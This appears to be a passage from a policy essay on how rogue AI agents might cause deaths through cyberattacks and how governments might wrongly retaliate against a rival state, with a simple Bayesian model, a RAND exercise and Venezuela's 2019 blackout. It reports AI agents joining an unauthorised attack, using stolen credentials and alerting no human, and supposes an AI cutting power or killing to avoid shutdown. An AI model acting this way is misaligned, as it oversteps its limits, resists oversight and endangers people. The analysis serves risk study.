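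Sanctions and indictments don't directly affect an AI, though they matter a great deal to the company that built it. Training might restrain it instead, since developers teach models to refuse harmful actions. Some of the July agents held back. One found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers and decided on ethical grounds not to, though it went on using stolen credentials. Another refused to take part in the attack. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email a real researcher and ask for access to data, and that agent complied.

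These were exceptions, and METR found that ethical concerns only rarely limited what the agents did. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them soon joined in. METR found no agent that alerted a human. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its assignment but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it".

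One careful AI agent makes little difference among many, because another can do what it refuses to do. A government has a similar problem with its own hackers, but it can give them all the same order and punish anyone who ignores it.

Better training may help, but the evidence conflicts. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model faces a hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, went beyond its authorised target in 48 percent of cases when it ran without the usual safeguards. OpenAI reports that Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* says AISI found that Astra would still pursue actions outside its assignment. The Next Web reported that an early version of Astra, without its cyber safeguards, carried out an unrequested simulated attack in 29 percent of AISI's runs, compared with 6 percent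 for Sol. The two tests measured different things, and it may also be easier to train a model to avoid repeating a known incident than to make it careful in general.

None of this shows what the July agents would have done if lives had been at stake. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to examine whether an agent would have done something more severe in other circumstances, but its agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question. METR also had to use AI agents to read most of the records, and it warned that those agents may have described the behaviour too charitably.

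### Killing on purpose, as a side effect or by accident

An AI might kill deliberately because someone's death was its goal or would help it reach another goal. For example, it might kill people to keep them from turning it off. It might also keep following an instruction to kill after the person who gave the instruction had lost control of the AI. The published accounts of the 2026 incidents do not describe any aim to kill.

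That is only mildly reassuring, because an AI with such an aim would do best to behave well until it could survive the response. It could look the same as a harmless AI for years. Developers try to tell the two apart partly by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. According to Futurum Group, Astra's reasoning is shorter and more compressed than Sol's, which gives developers less to examine.

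An AI could also cause deaths without intending to, by doing damage for some other purpose. Suppose engineers in an office building are trying to shut down an AI's copies, and the AI cuts the building's power to delay them. Someone on an upper floor who depends on a breathing machine could die. The AI may have known that a power cut could hurt people but given that risk too little weight.

The July agents broke things when it was useful. Some tried to bring down the programs they had been told to attack, hoping that easier versions would load in their place. Those were only test programs, and at least one agent chose not to damage Hugging Face's servers. It is hard to know whether an AI would be as careful with a power supply if its own survival were at stake.

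An accident requires no such choice. Suppose an agent looking for spare computing power gets into the network of a company that fills oxygen cylinders for hospitals. It restarts a device that seems idle, but the device controls the pumps that fill the cylinders, and the restart erases its settings. Filling stops on a Friday evening, and the small weekend staff can't get it going again. By Sunday a hospital is running short of oxygen and has to move its sickest patients, one of whom dies on the way. The agent left the network days ago without learning what the device did. To investigators, this looks like an attack on a hospital's oxygen supply by someone who demanded no ransom.

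Human hackers cause accidents too, as WannaCry and the shutdowns at Petro Rabigh showed. An AI that has read thousands of equipment manuals might recognise the pump controller when a hurried human would not. But it would still have to stop and check, and the July agents often acted on guesses. Some thought Hugging Face's servers might host parts of their test, but the agents that looked found no sign of this. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and then went ahead.

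They also caused at least one breakdown, apparently without intending to. OpenAI says that on 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, heavy traffic from agents knocked out the internal service that supplied their software. The failure did little harm because the service only supported research. A similar overload could be dangerous at a company that schedules ambulances.

An agent that tampers with shared software is even less able to predict whom it will affect. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of Anthropic's models ran on 15 systems. Any of them could in principle have belonged to a hospital or a water company.

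A rogue AI seems most likely to cause a first death by accident. An accident does not require an AI that is hostile or even indifferent to people, and it becomes more likely as more agents work on networks they don't understand. Fear of being found would do little to prevent one, because the agent would not know that it was doing anything likely to attract attention.

### From a simulated plant to a real one

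Difficulty may restrain an AI less as its skills improve. AISI tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, Cooling Tower, requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it. As of early May no model had done so, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in three of ten attempts.

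Because there were only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But within weeks, models had gone from never completing the attack to sometimes completing it. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the models it tested afterwards improved faster than that.

A real plant is much harder to attack than AISI's simulated networks, which are small and undefended and give the model access that a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI says its results do not show how well these skills would work against defended systems. A real plant also has customised equipment, physical safeguards and engineers who can take over by hand. A model can fail repeatedly in a simulation, but a failed attempt at a refinery may shut the plant down and bring in investigators.

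A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, also had limits. It could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by the security firm Irregular. Many real targets are far less secure, though, as the default passwords in Poland showed.

Simulations can also understate the danger. AISI limits how much computing a model may use in each attempt and thinks that recent models would do better with more. A rogue AI might run hundreds of copies of itself for weeks. Someone else might also have done the hardest part of the attack already. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a test in which one model used the progress a different model had made against the same target. On a real network, an AI might similarly use access that a government's hackers had spent a year preparing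 for a future war. It could then cause damage that the government had been careful to avoid.

However, attackers can contribute to a death without mastering industrial equipment, as the Synnovis case showed. On AISI's simulated corporate network, the newer Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, twice its success rate on Cooling Tower, although that difference could be chance. If ordinary business networks are easier targets, the first deaths from a rogue AI are more likely to be indirect, like the one after the Synnovis attack, than to come from an explosion. Governments have responded mildly to such deaths when they blamed criminals, but they might respond differently if they believed another state had deliberately cut off a hospital's oxygen.

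## The decision to retaliate when the wrong state is blamed

Suppose that one January a rogue AI looking for spare computing power gets into an electricity company's control network. It restarts machines it doesn't understand, and two million people lose power for three days. Forty of them die from the cold, from the fumes of generators they ran indoors, or because their breathing machines stopped. By the time anyone investigates, the AI has moved on to other networks.

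The investigators find familiar tools left behind by hackers working for a rival state, who had been inside the same network for a year. The rival did break in, but it had nothing to do with the blackout. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, a study of how hacking could escalate a US-China crisis, explains why this mistake would be easy to make. A defender usually can't tell whether an intruder is spying on a network or preparing to attack it, and the intruder can switch from one to the other without leaving any sign. A government that found its rival inside the grid after 40 deaths might see little reason to keep looking for another attacker.

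### When retaliation pays

The decision can be put into a simple model. Let p be the probability that the rival is guilty, G the gain from punishing a guilty state (mainly by discouraging another attack), and L the loss from striking an innocent one, which may hit back. Doing nothing counts as zero. On average, retaliating is then worth pG − (1 − p)L, which is more than zero when

p > L / (G + L)

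The numbers in this table, and all the others used with the model below, are illustrative.

| Situation | G | L | Retaliation pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths, non-military response | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 40 deaths, non-military response | 3 | 4 | 0.57 |
| 40 deaths, military response | 3 | 10 | 0.77 |

If nobody has died, the government should be at least 80 percent sure before it hacks back or imposes harsh sanctions, because punishing the wrong state does four times as much harm as punishing the right one does good. Deaths raise G, the benefit of punishing the right state, since letting a deadly attack pass might invite another. The threshold then falls to 57 percent, so the government would act on much weaker evidence even though its investigators know no more than before. This is roughly how governments would behave if the harm view is correct.

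A military response raises L, because bombing an innocent state may lead it to start a war. This raises the threshold back to 0.77, close to where it began. Deaths can therefore make some retaliation much easier to justify without making bombing much easier to justify.

### Deaths as evidence about the culprit

The deaths should also affect p. States have rarely if ever killed one another's citizens by hacking, so a deadly attack in a quiet year is a little out of character for one. Suppose the traces in the network, taken alone, give a probability of 0.95 that the state is guilty and 0.05 that an AI is. Suppose also that the probability of an attack like this is only 0.1 if the state is the intruder, because it would normally save its access for a war, but 0.6 if an AI is, because it might blunder into one. By Bayes' rule,

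p = (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.6) = 0.095 / 0.125 = 0.76

Suppose states carry out 950 of 1,000 intrusions with similar traces, and AIs carry out the other 50. If the states cause 95 deadly blackouts and the AIs cause 30, a state is responsible for 95 of the 125 blackouts, or 76 percent.

At 0.76, the government is sure enough for a non-military response but just short of the 0.77 needed for a military one. The numbers are invented, so the gap of 0.01 is not significant. The fall from 0.95 does matter, because a government that ignored what the deaths implied about the culprit would think it was well above the threshold for bombing.

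Doubt about who attacked is also a stronger reason against bombing than against sanctions. A strike that clears the threshold is better than doing nothing, but it may still be worse than sanctions. If G is 3 for both responses, sanctions are always the better choice because a mistake does less harm. To prefer a strike, the government has to believe that it would achieve more. If G stays at 3 for sanctions, a strike needs a G of about 3.3 to beat them when p is 0.95, and about 4.9 when p is 0.76.

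These results depend heavily on the inputs, and the 0.6 is little more than a guess, because no rogue AI is known to have caused a blackout. State hackers also make dangerous mistakes, as the shutdowns at Petro Rabigh showed. If the probability of a deadly attack by the state is 0.2 instead of 0.1, p falls only to 0.86. If the initial probability of an AI is 0.01 instead of 0.05, p is still 0.94. The most likely mistake in practice is probably that investigators never consider an AI, in which case the deaths cannot lead them to suspect one.

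Deaths may also be taken as evidence that a state was responsible. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, observes that the more severe an attack is, the fewer suspects are capable of it. This reasoning made sense when only a few governments could seriously damage a power grid, but it becomes less convincing as AI systems get better at attacking industrial equipment.

Blagden also thinks people exaggerate the problem of identifying attackers. Anyone who uses hacking to coerce a government has to reveal what they want, and the victim can then threaten those interests without knowing exactly who the attacker is. Russia, for example, could respond to an attack by an unknown NATO member by harming something that all the members value. He admits that this risks harming innocent states. His approach would work particularly badly here, because the AI was not trying to get anything from the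 government. Officials who asked who benefited from the blackout would probably blame the rival again.

### Deaths as the opening of a war

Leaders might draw the opposite conclusion from the deaths. A state has good reasons not to kill people by hacking in peacetime, but most of them disappear if it is about to go to war. Leaders who already fear a war might put the probability of a deadly attack by the state at 0.5 instead of 0.1. If the other numbers stay the same, p is then 0.94. G may also rise, because striking first might disrupt the invasion they expect.

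*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* suggests several reasons why leaders might think this way. In a crisis they tend to assume the worst about an opponent, and they may treat even the discovery of an intruder as a sign that a conventional attack is imminent. The study cites work by the political scientist Rose McDermott suggesting that people surprised by a hack are more likely to think it was deliberate. Intrusions that specialists consider routine may also alarm senior officials, and the specialists may not be in the room to tell them so.

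The United States had a mild version of this scare in 1998, when intruders got into the networks its military used for logistics and communications at a time of tension with Iraq. John Campbell, the general in charge of information operations for the Joint Staff, worried that they could disrupt a deployment. Nobody had died, and officials had time to find out who was responsible. Several parts of the government had begun preparing a response by the time investigators found that the intruders were three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

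A government can reasonably suspect that a deadly blackout is the start of a war if it and a rival are already massing troops, but much less so in peacetime with no buildup. A state that opens a war with a blackout presumably plans to follow it with military action, such as missile strikes or an invasion. If the rival's forces haven't moved after two or three days, the blackout was probably not the start of a war. Further cyberattacks would be much weaker evidence of war than troop movements, because other copies of the AI could be causing them.

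### RAND's simulated attack on Los Angeles

RAND gave a similar problem to people who might have to advise a president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. The 50 players were 7 current or former senior officials, 10 current or former government staff and 33 analysts. One group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had nine junior analysts among its twelve players and no senior officials.

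Each group spent two hours acting as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level body that advises the president on national security. They learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and they heard reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody told the players who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

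All four groups discussed who was most likely responsible, and their preferred response depended heavily on the answer. If China was responsible, the players said, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should respond forcefully enough to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they would want China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They did not think the United States could mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

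A government that strikes the wrong state may also lose the partner it most needs against the real attacker, which is still free to attack again. L has not included this loss so far. If including it raised L from 10 to 17, the threshold for a military response would rise from 0.77 to 0.85.

The players also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would help no matter who was guilty. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In the hypothetical blackout, the government could take similar steps on the first day without accusing anyone. These steps would protect people while the investigation continued, though they would not satisfy a public that wanted someone punished.

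The exercise is better evidence of how officials would reason than of what they would do. Smith and colleagues don't report how many players favoured each response, and players who said an attack by China would be an act of war did not necessarily favour bombing China. All the players were advising an American president, so the exercise can't show how the Chinese government would handle the same doubt. The players also learned the right answer after a week, which a real government might never do. Reports of attacks worldwide gave them a clue that this was not an ordinary attack by one state on another, and a single blackout in one country would not provide that clue.

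### Public anger and time pressure

In the model, doing nothing has no downside, but a leader who did nothing after 40 deaths might lose the next election. If A is the leader's loss from doing nothing, retaliation is better for the leader than doing nothing when p exceeds (L − A) / (G + L). If A is 2, the threshold for a military response falls from 0.77 to 0.62, so a p of 0.76 is now high enough. The leader then benefits from ordering a strike even though, on average, the country loses slightly more than it gains.

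According to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, angry people tend to be more optimistic and more willing to take risks, so an angry leader might also overestimate G and underestimate L. The railway experiment suggested that the public may not insist on firm proof either.

The model also assumes that the government has to decide at once. With 40 dead and p at 0.76, a non-military response is worth 1.32 on average (0.76 × 3 − 0.24 × 4). If the government could wait until it was certain and punish the state only if it was guilty, the average would be 2.28 (0.76 × 3). It should wait unless the delay would reduce this value by more than about 40 percent. Real investigations seldom produce certainty, so waiting is worth less than 2.28, but it would often still be better than responding at once.

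Fear of a second attack is the strongest reason not to wait. The RAND players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses. Such a response makes sense if the suspected state is guilty and a strike would stop further attacks, but striking that state would not prevent them if the attacker is a rogue AI.

### A denial that nobody can check

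The accused state would deny responsibility, but its denial would provide almost no evidence of innocence. If an innocent state always denies an attack and a guilty one denies it 95 times in 100, a denial lowers p only from 0.76 to 0.75.

Opening its networks to foreign investigators would be far more convincing. Suppose an innocent state has a 0.4 probability of agreeing to this and a guilty one has a 0.1 probability. If the state agrees, p falls to 0.44, too low for any of the responses in the table. If it refuses, p rises to 0.83, which is enough for a military strike. These numbers assume that most innocent states would refuse, because the investigators would see their other secrets. The rival in the hypothetical case has an especially good reason to refuse, because its hackers were in the grid. It would have to admit to the intrusion while denying that it caused the blackout, and few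 people would believe the denial.

### Venezuela's blackout of 2019

Venezuela's government has already blamed another state for a deadly blackout without proof. On 7 March 2019 the power failed across the country, and in most areas it stayed off for more than five days. Viscidi and Graham (2019) report in *Blackouts in Venezuela* that at least 26 people died in hospitals, where dialysis machines and ventilators for premature babies stopped working.

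President Nicolás Maduro accused the United States of a cyberattack on the Guri hydroelectric complex, which supplied about 80 percent of Venezuela's electricity. He offered no evidence. He argued that the attack had used "a technology that only the government of the United States possesses", according to The Irish Times' *Venezuela blames US for blackouts and orders diplomats to leave*. This is the same kind of inference as Blagden's, that a severe attack must have come from one of the few actors capable of it.

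Venezuelan energy experts rejected the accusation, saying that Guri's operating systems were not connected to the internet and that breaking in physically would have been almost impossible. According to Viscidi and Graham, the likely cause was a wildfire that overheated one of the main lines from the dam, which overloaded the others. Two engineers said that workers had stopped clearing the brush under the lines three years earlier. There was probably no attacker. The model above leaves out that possibility, and including it would lower p further.

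The number of deaths was uncertain too. Julio Castro, a doctor who led the group Doctors for Health, counted 24 deaths in public hospitals by the evening of 11 March. He said the blackout had probably made existing illnesses worse, but he did not directly attribute any deaths to it. About three weeks later, NBC Boston's *Venezuela's Hospitals See Rising Death Toll From Blackouts* reported that he now counted at least 46 deaths and called them a direct result of the blackout. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (IACHR) noted that the government had published no figures for several hospitals. According to IACHR (2019), civil society groups had reported 25 deaths, and some sources alleged that 20 people had died after missing dialysis. A government deciding how to respond in the first week would have been unsure who caused the blackout and how many people it had killed.

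Venezuela's response was mild for a grave accusation. It gave American diplomats 72 hours to leave, although the United States had already announced it was withdrawing them. The chief prosecutor asked the supreme court to investigate the opposition leader Juan Guaidó, whom the United States recognised as president, for taking part in the supposed sabotage.

This is weak evidence of how a strong state would respond. If Venezuela had used force against the United States, it would have suffered badly even if its accusation had been correct. In the model, G would have been negative, so retaliation would not have been worthwhile at any level of certainty. Maduro also may not have believed the accusation. The alternative explanation was that his own government had neglected the grid, so he had a good reason to blame a foreign attacker, just as President Trump had reasons in 2026 to blame Minnesota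 instead of Iran.

The case is better evidence of how hard it is to clear an innocent state. Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, denied any involvement on 11 March and blamed "years and years of neglect", according to The Washington Times (2019). He could not prove this to people who distrusted him, and their suspicion had some basis, since the United States openly wanted Maduro gone and did hack his government. The Latin Times, summarising an investigation by Wired, describes a CIA hack of Venezuela's military payroll system while the Trump administration was trying to unseat Maduro. Lillis, Lyngaas and Atwood, in *CIA cyberattacks targeting the Maduro regime didn’t satisfy Trump*, report that the agency also disabled the network of Maduro's intelligence service in the last year of Trump's first term. A state that regularly hacks its rival will struggle to convince anyone that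 it did not carry out a particular attack.

An innocent state might find it even harder to clear itself after a blackout caused by an AI. After Venezuela's 2019 blackout, experts could at least point to a fire and an overgrown power line. An AI's mistake might leave only some altered settings in a network where a rival's hackers had also been at work. Old accusations can also make new ones easier. According to *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, Venezuela first blamed Washington for such a cyberattack in 2019. In December 2025 its state oil company blamed the American government for another, which independent researchers have not confirmed.

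### An AI run from another state's territory

A state may be partly responsible for an attack it did not order. Suppose investigators discover the AI and trace it to rented computers in the rival's territory. The rival may have known about the AI and done nothing, or a company under its laws may have built the AI and lost control of it.

International law generally holds a state responsible for what its officials do and for what others do on its instructions or under its direction or control. A rogue AI is by definition under no state's control, so its attack would not normally count as any state's act. An AI that escaped from a state's military would be a harder case. A state is responsible for soldiers who exceed their orders, and a victim could argue that the same rule should apply to the state's software, but no court has decided this.

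A state can also be responsible for failing to act. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate the rights of other states. By the same reasoning, a state that knew a dangerous AI was running in its data centres and did nothing could owe compensation for the deaths it caused. If the state didn't know, the case against it would be much weaker.

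A state can owe compensation without being a lawful target. Britain sent minesweepers into Albanian waters after the explosions without Albania's consent, and the court ruled that this violated Albania's sovereignty. Since then the United States and some other countries have claimed a right to use force against armed groups in a state that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Other governments reject that doctrine, and it is unclear whether it would cover bombing a data centre to stop an AI.

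The practical case for asking the host government first is stronger than the legal one. That government can have the computers switched off without killing anyone, and it is much less likely to help after an air strike. The RAND players wanted a back channel to China set up in advance for such requests. They also wanted a way to find out quickly who owned an AI and whether it had caused harm by accident.

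The AI's owner could be a company in the victim's own country that doesn't yet know it is responsible. OpenAI was in that position for a week after the Hugging Face attack. If similar agents had blacked out an American city and killed 40 people, the president could have spent that week deciding whether to bomb a foreign country for something an American company's AI had done.
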